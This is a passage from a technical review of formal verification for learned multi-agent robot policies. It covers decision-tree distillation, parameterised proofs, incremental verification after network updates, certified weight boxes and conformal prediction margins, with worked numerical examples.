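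Properties with a time limit are decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether they hold, given enough computing time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that properties without a time limit are not decidable in general, even for a single agent. A recurrent network, which has memory, can in theory simulate any computer program. A method that could always tell whether the network's output will ever exceed a threshold could therefore tell whether any program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Hosseini and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier undecidability proof for policies without memory, which tried to build a function with a jump out of continuous functions.

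Many individual cases can still be settled. A single violation within k steps disproves "always", and showing that every run reaches the goal within k steps proves "eventually". To disprove "eventually", the verifier can look for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, since the agent could repeat that loop forever. To prove "always", it can look for a forward-invariant set of safe states, meaning one that no run can leave, that contains every permitted start. In both searches, a state includes the contents of the networks' memories.

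With this last method, Hosseini and colleagues proved in 5 to 12 s that one policy would keep a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a second policy, the verifier timed out after 10,000 s on each of two of the four angle limits. A third policy failed the test within 3 s. All three policies controlled a single cart, and the verifier used a piecewise-linear approximation of its motion.

Verification time grows quickly as the horizon gets longer. For a simulated lunar lander, checking a limit on its tilt at the tenth step took 7 to 9 minutes. The best earlier method took 23 to 37 minutes, and an older one took more than two hours for the fifth step.

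The largest team had four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight neurons. The agents could start anywhere in a square and had to spread out over four landmarks. The verifier checked one formula for whether the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, and another for whether it would keep returning to one. Each formula nested two time limits of up to nine steps, so it could look up to 18 steps ahead, or 1.8 seconds at ten decisions per second. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the time limit. Neither formula covered collisions, so these tests do not show how far ahead the method could verify a separation limit for four robots.

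Updating even one agent invalidates the whole result, because the networks' weights are coefficients in the constraints. The formula and the model of the environment remain usable, but the solver has to start again. Checking one agent at a time would limit the work, but Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question when such checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

### Verifying a simpler copy

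In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) replaced each network with a decision tree before verification. A decision tree computes its output through a series of simple tests, such as whether the nearest target is at most three cells away, so it is much easier than a network to translate into the language of a model checker.

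In one study, drones search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid and exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128 codes. The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions of the trained networks and fitted a decision tree with about 1,800 questions for each drone. On new data, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed 78.2% of the time, so most of the improvement came from features the researchers designed, such as distances and the number of neighbours in radio range.

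The model checker, PRISM, computes the probability that a property holds over an episode of up to 200 steps. Of the 8.8 × 10¹⁵ joint states of two drones, only about 160,000 can occur, because the drones move one cell at a time and follow their trees. PRISM checks the drones in pairs and adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs. If the probability for each pair is correct, the sum can't be lower than the probability of at least one collision.

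With five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The results below include the safety requirements and one of the two failures. In the other failure, the drones did not specialise in different roles often enough (68.8%, against a required 75%).

| Property | Requirement | Verified model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
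| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The group gets stuck | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| The radio network stays connected | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The group captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

These are probabilities per episode, so a group that flew 1,000 episodes a day would still have about three collisions a day at 0.3%.

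The proof about the trees implies almost nothing strict about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal derive one link between the two. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of decisions, then over H steps the network's collision probability is at most the tree's probability plus H × ε. Here that is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2,

or 420%, which is no limit at all. To guarantee the required 1%, the tree could disagree in only about one decision in 29,000, instead of one in 48. Even this treats the team as a single decision-maker. With five drones, any of the five trees could disagree at each step, so the bound would be up to five times looser.

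The 0.3% is also not a strict bound for a team of trees. When PRISM checks a pair, it replaces the other drones with a statistical model of how they usually move, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. According to the paper, this could shift each pair's result by up to 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but the possible error alone exceeds it.

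The best evidence about the networks is therefore the simulation in the last column, in which they collided in about 20 of 10,000 episodes. They did better than the verified model on all six properties simulated, which is reassuring, but this was not guaranteed. The differences for the three safety properties were at most 0.6 percentage points, though larger than the stated statistical uncertainty. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a strict guarantee. They propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect would raise the collision figure to about 0.8%.

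Where the disagreements occurred helps explain why the safety results matched so well. Only 7% of them occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas. After retraining, more of the disagreements could occur near potential collisions even if the overall rate stayed at 2.1%, so a new tree with the same agreement score could be less reliable for judging safety. One way to avoid this problem would be to fly the trees instead of the networks, although performance would be somewhat worse.

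After an update, engineers have to build new trees and a new model of the neighbours, then rerun the verification. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, fast enough to repeat every night. Larger groups are harder to verify because the risk is summed over every pair. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03% each the total would be 1.35%, and the group would fail the requirement.

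A mixed fleet also needs more checks. If two of five drones receive the update, then of the ten pairs, one runs only the new policy, three run only the old one and six run both. The model of the neighbours would also have to come from simulations of the mixed group. All these results assume that the drones start in random positions. A fleet that takes off from one crowded launch pad would need its own verification, which the tool can do with the existing trees.

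### Verifying the plan and leaving the details to learning

Engineers can restrict what the networks may do and verify those restrictions without analysing the networks themselves. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method they called assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. They described the task as an abstract model with few states, used a model checker to find a plan that met the safety requirements in that model, and let the robots learn the details within the limits of the plan. They demonstrated the method on a patrol by several robots.

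An illustrative patrol shows why the model can be so small. Three robots inspect ten rooms, and the abstract model records only which room each robot is in. It has 10³ = 1,000 joint states, compared with 64 million for three robots on the 400-cell grid. One room contains radiation, and each visit to it has a 1% chance of damaging the robot. The team's risk of any damage must stay below 5% per shift. Five visits give a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% and six give 5.9%, so the verified plan allows at most five. The policies choose the routes, the speeds and which robot enters, but the control software blocks a sixth visit.

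As with the safety layers described earlier, this guarantee can hold after retraining because the argument for it does not depend on the policies. The team will make no more than five visits as long as the block stays in place and counts all the robots' visits together. An abstract plan can limit what happens over a whole shift, while the safety layers cover the next few seconds.

However, the model's 1% risk per visit may depend on the policy. Suppose the old policy took 20 s to inspect the room, and the new one takes 40 s because it has learned to take better pictures. If the risk per visit doubles to 2%, five visits give a total risk of 9.6%, and the plan no longer meets the requirement even though the robots still follow it.

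One remedy is for the restrictions to limit how long each visit can last. Another is to keep updating the model with data from the running system and repeat the verification when the model's numbers change, an approach known as a runtime model. With 1,000 states, the verification is quick, but collecting the data may be slow. At five visits per shift, it could take months of damage reports to notice that a 1% risk had become 2%. Recording how long each visit lasts would reveal the problem within a few shifts.

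The robots must also do what the abstract model assumes. If a robot on its way to another room can stray into the radiation, a limit on planned visits isn't enough. Someone has to verify or enforce that the robots move as planned, which is harder for drones in open air than for carts behind doors. Marzari and colleagues note that related methods, which block unsafe actions while the system runs, have so far worked mainly on small problems with discrete states.

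### Proving a property for any number of robots

Warehouses often add and remove robots, and a proof for 50 robots does not automatically cover 51. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for any number of robots at once. It often relies on a cutoff, a number c such that if the property holds for c robots, it also holds for every larger group.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with robots that each move along their own track. A robot starts at position 0, moves forward one position at a time and halts when its sensor reads 3 or more. The sensor can be wrong by 1 in either direction. The robot must halt at position 2, 3 or 4.

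At position 1 the sensor shows at most 2, so the robot never halts too early. At positions 2 and 3 it may halt. At position 4 the sensor shows at least 3, so the robot always halts in time. The requirement concerns only one robot and its cutoff is 1, so this check also proves the requirement for a thousand robots.

A second requirement is that a robot that has halted can be sure that any other robot is in the target area. This requirement mentions two robots, so the cutoff is 2. The model checker confirmed it for two robots in under 0.1 s, which proves the requirement for every larger group. Direct checking took 18 s for 30 robots, with about 10²⁷ joint states, and 868 s for 60. For 90 robots, the program had not finished building the model after an hour.

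In the class of systems that Kouvaros and Lomuscio study, the smallest cutoff is always the number of robots that the formula refers to. For example, "at most two robots are in the aisle" is false when three robots are there, so the formula has to refer to three. A check with only two robots would always pass, so it would prove nothing about larger groups.

The proof works because additional robots add no new behaviour. Each robot either acts alone, based only on its own state, or takes part in a step that all robots perform together. A third robot can copy the first, so the first two can do the same things with or without it. But carts that brake for each other don't fit this description, because a third cart can block an aisle and force the other two into a situation they would never have met without it.

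*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a simple battle scenario in which the outcome depends on the number of attackers. A cannon defends a position against robots that must pass one of two waypoints. It blocks one waypoint and fires at the other, and each shot hits at least one robot there. A single attacker never gets through, but if two arrive together, one of them may, so a proof that the defence holds against one attacker doesn't extend to two. The paper's method works backwards from the unsafe states to check whether a group of any size could reach them, without using a cutoff.

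*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, extends the approach to agents with neural components. Each agent uses a neural network to perceive its situation and a conventional program to choose an action. The method reduces verification for any number of agents to checks on systems with a limited number of agents, which existing tools for neural agents can perform. It covers only properties with a time limit, because verification without one is undecidable here too.

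They also look for an emergence threshold, the group size at or above which a property always holds. This is useful for tasks that a small group cannot do, such as searching an area that takes many robots to cover. They tested their method on a game in which agents take turns guarding a colony. Guarding lowers an agent's health, resting restores it, and every agent loses health if nobody is on guard.

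This model still leaves out much of what matters for moving robots. An agent can tell which actions the group has just performed, but not which agents performed them or how many did. For example, a cart could detect that some cart had braked, but not whether it was the one in front. All the agents must be copies of the same template. The model also separates neural perception from programmed action, so a network that turned observations directly into motor commands would not fit.

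A policy update changes the template, which invalidates the proof for every group size. Engineers have to repeat the proof, but only for the small systems to which the method reduces the problem. Adding robots with the same policy requires no new proof. A fleet that mixes old and updated robots contains two templates. Felli and colleagues allow several templates with any number of robots of each, so one proof could in principle cover every stage of a gradual rollout. Their robots follow simple programmed rules, though, so the method would have to be extended to cover two versions of a neural policy.

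## Can the old proof be reused for the new network?

Repeating a closed-loop proof after every policy update can take hours, which may be acceptable for a monthly release but not for robots that learn during operation. Engineers can save time by using records from the old proof to check the new network, or by confining the update to weights that a single proof already covers. The main papers here on faster checking date from 2021 to 2023, and the work on confining updates of learned policies is from 2026.

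### Splitting a problem into cases

Many exact verifiers for neural networks use a method called branch and bound. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, illustrate it with a network that has one input, x, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose x lies between −5 and 3, and y must never exceed 12.

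The verifier first computes bounds for each neuron. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 10 and the second's between 0 and 3, so y is at most 13. This bound neither proves nor disproves the property, because the neurons reach their maximums at different inputs, the first at x = −5 and the second at x = 3.

The verifier therefore splits the inputs into two cases, or branches:

- If x lies between −5 and −1, the first neuron gives 2 to 10 and the second gives 0, so y is at most 10.
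- If x lies between −1 and 3, the neurons give at most 2 and 3, so y is at most 5.

Both results are below 12, so the property holds. The cases form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the two solved cases as its leaves. The verifier splits any unsolved leaf again and stops when it has solved every leaf or found an input that violates the property.

For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead. One branch assumes the neuron is on and the other assumes it is off, which makes the neuron linear in both. Good splits keep the tree small, but finding them takes time, and a verifier that starts from scratch has to find them again after every update.

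### Starting from the old tree

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the old tree and start the new proof at its leaves. If the weight −2 in the example becomes −2.1, the verifier computes bounds of 10.5 and 5.1 for the two leaves. It skips the calculation at the root, which would have failed again.

The verifier reuses only the list of cases from the old proof, which still covers every input, and computes all the bounds with the new weights. A badly chosen list can therefore slow verification, but it can't make the verifier accept an unsafe network. If an old case no longer passes, the verifier splits it further.

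Pruning the tree first saves more time. After the first proof, the method scores each split by how much it tightened the bounds on the branch that improved less. If a split barely helped, the method removes it and keeps only one of the two subtrees below it. In an example with four neurons, a proof from scratch needs nine bounding calculations. Starting from the old leaves reduces this to five, and pruning reduces it to three. The scores also guide any new splits.

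Ugare and colleagues tested the method on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons and on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The table shows the method's speedup over a verifier starting from scratch, so values below 1 mean it was slower.

| Change to the weights | Image classifiers | Aircraft networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 16 bits | 1.87–4.43 | 9.5 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 1.25–2.02 | 3.1 |
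| Random changes of 2% | 1.29–1.97 | – |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57–1.57 | – |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57–1.05 | – |

The largest time savings came from hard problems. One proof took 1.7 s instead of 75.5 s because pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy proofs became slightly slower, but they took little time anyway.

With random weight changes of 10%, reuse was slower than starting over for four of the five classifiers, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more than typical fine-tuning does, since fine-tuning often affects some layers more than others. But these tests included neither a fine-tuned network nor a retrained robot policy. Engineers who don't know whether the old tree will help can run both methods in parallel and stop when either finishes.

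All these proofs also concern single decisions. For a classifier, the property is that small changes to an image don't change its label. In a closed-loop proof, small differences add up over many steps, so the old tree would probably become unsuitable after smaller updates than those tested.

Some updates are meant to repair a network that has failed verification. For these, *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents a verifier that first searches the branch where the old network violated the property. If the violation is still possible there, the verifier often finds it quickly. Otherwise, it searches the branches that the first run never reached, starting with the nearest, and then rechecks those that were safe before.

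Yang and colleagues report that reusing the old proof was faster in most cases, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the property held both before and after the change. Where it was slower, they found signs that a small change to the weights had substantially altered the network's behaviour. The size of an update is therefore only a rough guide to whether the old proof will be useful.

### One result for a range of weights

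Sometimes a proof has enough slack that engineers don't need to run the verifier again. Ugare and colleagues derive a limit for updates that change only the last layer. Suppose the property requires one output to be at least zero, and the old proof shows that it is always at least 0.6. If the signals entering the last layer have a combined size of at most 3, the old proof still holds for any change to that layer's weights of size up to

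0.6 / 3 = 0.2.

Here "size" means the square root of the sum of squares. A larger change may also be safe, but it needs a new check.

An interval network uses the slack in a proof more generally by replacing each weight with a range. In the small example, let the weight −2 lie anywhere between −2.1 and −1.9:

| Inputs | Bounds on y with weight −2 | Bounds on y with weights from −2.1 to −1.9 |
|---|---|---|
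| −5 to −1 | 2 to 10 | 1.9 to 10.5 |
| −1 to 3 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5.1 |

The output stays below 12 for every weight between −2.1 and −1.9, so an update that changes the weight to −2.07 requires no new verification.

The range could extend as far as −2.4, where the output can reach exactly 12. At −2.5, the network actually violates the property, because x = −5 gives 12.5. In a large network, the calculation often fails much earlier, because the uncertainty grows from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

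Wei and Liu tested interval networks on a small network that predicts how a person will move. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and its predicted speeds and accelerations had to stay within set limits. They updated it 100 times and measured the average time per check.

| Method | All layers change | Only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
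| Reuse the branches | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| Reuse the branches and use an interval network | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Also store the results for the unchanged layers | – | 0.12 s |

When all the layers changed, reusing the branches and adding an interval network made the check about 27 times faster. The range of each interval was five times the largest change in a single update, so one result could cover several updates. Wei and Liu suggest computing the next interval network in the background while the current one is still valid.

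However, the method confirmed the property for only about 93% of the possible inputs. The full check confirmed it for 93.7%, so the interval network was not the main reason some inputs were left undecided. A wider range reduces how often new checks are needed but leaves more inputs undecided. The time savings also shrink when the weights change faster. A robot that learns during operation should therefore keep running its last approved weights until the new ones pass a check, and it needs a safe response for undecided inputs.

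### Keeping an update inside the proven range

Wei and Liu choose a range that should cover the next few updates, then check whether every network in it is safe. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, instead find the largest range that passes the check and prevent the update from leaving it. They do this for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three stages.

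First, engineers label every action in every state as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. In the game Frozen Lake, for example, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. A short program can label the whole grid from a rule like this. The labels don't depend on how likely the agent is to slip, only on whether it could end up in a hole. States with at least one unsafe action are called safety-critical, and only these need further attention.

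Second, SafeAdapt computes a certified parameter region around the original policy's weights. The region is a box, which means that each weight θᵢ has its own permitted range:

θᵢ(old) − αᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ θᵢ(old) + αᵢ.

An optimiser makes the box as large as it can while the policies inside it remain provably safe. The method comes from 2025 work by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues on updating neural networks in general. To test a box, SafeAdapt propagates the ranges through the network, as in an interval network, to get a lower bound on the probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. It may rescale the network's scores before converting them to probabilities, but this doesn't change which action has the highest score.

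The combined probability required of the safe actions depends on how many there are. If there are two, it must exceed 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions share less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. With M safe actions, the threshold is M/(1 + M). SafeAdapt applies the highest threshold to all safety-critical states.

This test is sufficient but stricter than necessary, so SafeAdapt excludes some safe policies. Suppose a state has one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions with probability 0.1875 each. The agent would choose the safe action, but the policy would fail the test because 0.25 is below the threshold of 0.5.

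Third, engineers train the policy as usual, but after every training step they reset any weight that has left its range to the nearest limit. For example, if a weight must stay between 0.75 and 0.85 and a training step changes it to 0.88, they set it to 0.85. This is called clipping, and it takes almost no time and does not require a verifier.

The theorem says that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the original task. Since clipping keeps the weights in the box, this holds after every training step, and engineers know it before training begins. The theorem has four assumptions:

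- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy passes the probability test.
- In operation, the agent always takes the action with the highest score.

In the experiments, Anisimov and colleagues gave the original policies extra training on the labelled states before computing the box. A policy that performs well may still fail the probability test, so a fleet operator would probably need to do this extra training too.

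The last assumption matters for robots that learn during operation, because they often try less probable actions to find out whether those work better. The theorem doesn't cover these actions. A runtime safety filter could cover them, but the robots would then need a filter again.

The labels also cover only one step ahead, which is enough for an agent that can stop between any two cells. For a cart with momentum, engineers would also have to treat every state from which it can't stop in time as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest a related extension in which the labels come from a safety filter that checks several steps ahead.

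### What ordinary fine-tuning forgets

The researchers trained agents on one Frozen Lake grid, then adapted them to another with the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

| Policy | Old task: safety-critical states handled safely | Old task: safe runs | Old task: goal reached | New task: goal reached |
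|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the agent still chose a safe action in 88% of the safety-critical states, but only one run in ten was safe. An agent that makes one mistake on its usual route will keep failing there, even if it acts safely everywhere else. Elastic weight consolidation did better, but it only penalizes harmful changes, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

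The second game, Poisoned Apple, showed the opposite pattern. An agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary fine-tuning or elastic weight consolidation, the policies acted safely in only about 93% of the old task's safety-critical states, yet every test run on that task was safe. The agents had forgotten what to do in some states that they didn't visit during the test runs. Tests that only replayed normal operation would have missed this, and a change in traffic could later take a robot into one of those states.

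SafeAdapt acted safely in all of the old task's safety-critical states in both games. In Poisoned Apple, it also earned as much reward on the new task as ordinary fine-tuning did. The restriction hurt performance on the largest Frozen Lake grid (8 × 8), where SafeAdapt reached the new goal in 88% of runs and the other two methods always did. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that does well on the new task. Deeper networks make this problem worse because their bounds are looser, which tends to make the box smaller.

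These tests are small, with one agent at a time in a grid world. They support the theorem and show that useful learning is possible inside a box, but we can't infer from them how large the box would be for a robot with cameras and continuous movements.

### The old task is protected, the new one isn't

The guarantee covers only the original task. In Frozen Lake, the labels mark the old holes, so an agent following the updated policy may walk into a new hole without violating the theorem. If a warehouse moved its shelves and retrained its carts for the new layout, SafeAdapt would guarantee that the carts could drive safely in the old layout, but not in the new one.

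Many updates, though, leave the task unchanged. An operator may want the same carts to choose faster routes across the same floor, with the same loads and brakes. The old labels then describe exactly the dangers the updated carts will meet, and the guarantee covers what the operator needs. If the new policy has the carts carry heavier loads, so that they stop more slowly, some of the labels are wrong and the box must be recomputed.

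When the task changes, engineers can label the new task as well. If the adapted policy passes the probability test on both tasks, they can compute a second box around it and confine the next update to weights that lie in both boxes. For example, if the first box allows a weight from 0.75 to 0.85 and the second allows 0.82 to 0.90, the next update can use 0.82 to 0.85. Each additional task can only shrink this overlap, so a long series may leave little room for further learning. Anisimov and colleagues leave longer series to future work.

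If the task stays the same, engineers can compute a new box around the updated policy, because every policy in the current box passes the probability test. Repeating this step could gradually move a fleet's policy far from its original weights, with one certification for each new box instead of one for each training step.

### From one agent to a team

SafeAdapt's theorem covers one agent, so any conclusion about a team is an inference. The main difficulty is that an action's safety can depend on what the other robots do.

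Suppose, for example, that two carts share a warehouse floor divided into cells, and at every step each cart moves to an adjacent cell or waits. The carts stand on opposite sides of an empty cell, and their current policies make both wait. If cart 2 keeps waiting, cart 1 can safely enter the cell, so a box computed for cart 1 alone may include policies that enter. The same is true for cart 2. Each box is correct as long as the other cart's policy stays the same. But if an update changes both policies within their boxes, both carts may enter the cell and collide.

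Boxes computed separately are therefore not enough. We can see what a joint box would look like by reducing each policy to a single weight between 0 and 1 and having each cart enter if its weight is above 0.5. A combination is then unsafe only if both weights exceed 0.5. If we plot the two weights on the axes of a square, the unsafe combinations fill one corner and the safe ones form an L-shape that covers three-quarters of the area.

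No single box can fill an L-shape. The largest box that fits inside it covers half of the square, keeping one cart's weight at 0.5 or below and letting the other vary freely. Choosing a joint box therefore also means choosing which cart must give way. An optimiser that only maximises the size of the box would make this choice for thousands of encounters, and engineers might not like the resulting traffic rules.

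Labelling each cart's actions for the worst case would avoid joint boxes. An action is unsafe under this scheme if anything the neighbours could do would lead to a collision. A cart certified with these labels would be safe next to carts with any policy, or next to a forklift with a human driver. But the labels are too strict for a busy floor. Neither cart could enter the empty cell, even with the other one parked. Waiting may also count as unsafe, because a neighbour could drive into a stationary cart. A cart with shelves on both sides might then have no safe action, which would violate the theorem's second assumption.

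A traffic rule is more practical. For example, a cart may never enter an occupied cell, and if several carts are next to the same empty cell, only the one with priority may enter it. Priority could depend on the direction of approach, with north first, then east, south and west. Engineers label every action that breaks the rule as unsafe. If all carts follow the rule and move in step, no two carts can enter the same cell, and no cart can drive into a waiting one. Waiting is therefore always safe, and the second assumption holds.

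Each cart's box now guarantees that the cart follows the rule, whatever its neighbours' exact weights are. All the policies can change within their boxes at once, and a mixed fleet is safe as long as every cart's weights lie in a box certified for the same rule. This is similar to safety filters that divide the permitted closing speed between two robots, except that here the policies themselves satisfy the rule. The carts may lose some time, because one will wait for another that has priority but isn't going to enter the cell.

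The traffic rule also limits the number of labels. Labelling joint actions instead would require a label for every combination of positions and moves. On the 400-cell floor from the previous section, with five possible actions per cart, the numbers grow as follows:

| Carts | Joint states | Joint actions per state | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 25 | 4 million |
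| 3 | 64 million | 125 | 8 billion |

The traffic rule depends only on what is in the 12 cells a cart could reach in two moves. If each cell can be empty, blocked by a shelf or occupied by a cart, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible views and about 2.7 million labels, however many carts share the floor. A program can generate that many labels. But if the policy also receives one of 400 destinations, the number of states to check rises to about 213 million, compared with 64 cells in Frozen Lake's largest grid.

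Joint labels may still be necessary for limits that no local rule can express, such as keeping the whole group in radio contact. Many fleets run copies of the same network, which may help in that case. If all the robots update together, they have the same weights, so the proof only has to cover cases where every robot runs the same policy. Simple interval calculations can't use this fact because they let each copy's weights vary separately. The resulting box is smaller than necessary, but it also covers fleets where only some robots have updated, because the old and new weights both lie inside it.

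Real carts add two further problems. Their positions and speeds are continuous, so the proof would have to cover whole regions of states as well as every weight in the box, which would loosen the bounds again and leave less room for learning. Their sensors may also miss a neighbour or place it in the wrong cell. A policy that chooses the right action for every possible view can still cause a collision if the view is wrong.

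Finally, a box can prevent an update that the operator wants. Suppose the company decides that loaded carts should go first because they take longer to stop and start. A policy with this rule may lie outside the old boxes, so engineers would have to write new labels and compute new boxes. They also couldn't introduce the policy one cart at a time, because a cart running the old policy and arriving from the north would have priority under its own rule, and so would a loaded cart running the new policy and arriving from the east.

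## Do statistical guarantees survive when an update changes how everyone behaves?

A traffic rule protects carts only from neighbours that follow it. Pedestrians, forklift drivers and other companies' robots may not follow it, and engineers often have recordings of how they move but no reliable model. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses these recordings to set a bound that future prediction errors exceed with at most a chosen probability. It works for any predictor, including a neural network, but it assumes that the neighbours will keep behaving as they did in the recordings, and a policy update can change their behaviour.

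### A bound from past errors

Suppose a cart predicts where its neighbour will be over the next five seconds. To find out how wrong the predictions are, engineers record several runs and give each one a score, the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. Nine runs give these scores, sorted by size and in metres:

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.90.

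For N scores and a permitted failure rate α, the bound q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With nine runs and a failure rate of 20%, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.52 m.

The reasoning uses only the ranks of the scores. If the ten runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely, the next run's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined list. It exceeds the eighth-lowest of the nine old scores only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable.

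With nine scores and a failure rate of 5%, the formula sets the bound at the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at that rate requires at least 19 runs.

The cart can now add q to its separation limit. If the centres must stay 0.6 m apart, it plans a path that stays at least 0.6 + 0.52 = 1.12 m from the neighbour's predicted position. Because each score covers a whole run, the cart keeps its distance throughout the run with a probability of at least 80%.

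### Why the bound expires

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), illustrates the problem using a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves away from the car, at a speed that falls from 0.5 m/s when the car is 1 m away to 0.06 m/s when it is 4 m away. The predictor omits this reaction by design.

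If the car starts with a large margin, it keeps far away and the pedestrian walks almost straight. The prediction errors are small, so a fresh calibration gives a small margin. The car then drives closer, the pedestrian steps aside, and the errors grow. When the researchers used each new bound directly as the next margin, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the margin fell to almost zero in the early rounds, against a target of 90%, and recovered only once the margin stopped changing. The guarantee no longer held in those early rounds, although leaving the margin did not necessarily mean a collision, because this pedestrian moves away from the car.

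Collecting new data after every update isn't enough, because the new data change the margin, which changes the robot's plan, which in turn changes how the neighbours behave.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, because the system's own controller causes it. Their simulations show that a single calibration can make the margin too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, the actual position fell outside the margin in only 0.3% of predictions, against a limit of 15%, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck because of the wide margin. With three vehicles that all used margins, 40.4% of positions fell outside, against a limit of 10%.

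### Enlarging the margin before the update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how much an update could change the neighbours' behaviour and add that amount to the margin before the new plan goes into service. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. The robot carries out its current plan many times, and engineers record what the neighbours do.
2. They compute the bound q for these runs.
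3. They choose a new margin that covers q plus the largest change in the neighbours' movements that the next plan could cause.
4. The robot computes the best plan that is safe with this margin, and the next round begins.

The calculation compares two runs with the same random influences, one under the old plan and one under the new. If the neighbour was at most 0.8 m from its predicted position in the first run, and the new plan can move it by at most 0.1 m, it is at most 0.9 m from the prediction in the second. The method therefore needs a limit on how far the neighbour moves per unit of change in the plan:

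largest change in the neighbour's position ≤ β × largest change in the robot's commands.

The number β is a sensitivity bound. If the commands are speeds and β is 0.6, changing every command by up to 0.05 m/s shifts the neighbour's position by at most 3 cm at any time during the run.

Step 3 contains a circular problem, because the new margin depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the margin. One solution is to try different margins, compute the plan for each and choose the smallest margin that is large enough. A faster one uses a second bound, L, on how much the plan changes when the margin changes. If L is 0.5, a margin that is 10 cm smaller changes the commands by at most 0.05 m/s. The product κ = β × L, here 0.3, limits how much the neighbour's movement changes per metre of change in the margin. The new margin must then satisfy

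q + κ |r_new − r_old| ≤ r_new.

### How far the margin can move in one step

Suppose the current margin is r_old = 1.5 m, the latest runs give q = 0.8 m, and κ is 0.3. Reducing the margin to 0.8 m would change it by 0.7 m, and the resulting change in behaviour could raise the errors to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.01 m, which is larger than the new margin.

When the margin shrinks, the smallest value that satisfies the rule is

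r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ) = (0.8 + 0.45)/1.3 ≈ 0.96 m.

This reduces the margin by 0.54 m, so the errors can rise by at most 0.16 m, from 0.80 to 0.96 m. If the next runs again gave 0.8 m, the margin could fall to 0.84 m and then to 0.81 m. In practice q will change from round to round, because the neighbours react to the smaller margin.

When q is larger than the old margin, the margin has to grow, which can itself disturb the neighbours. If κ is below 1, the smallest sufficient margin is (q − κ r_old)/(1 − κ). The table shows the new margin for two calibration results when the old margin is 1.5 m.

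| κ | Next margin if q = 0.8 m | Next margin if q = 1.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 m | 1.61 m |
| 0.3 | 0.96 m | 1.64 m |
| 0.6 | 1.06 m | 1.75 m |
| 0.9 | 1.13 m | 2.50 m |
| 10 | 1.44 m | none |

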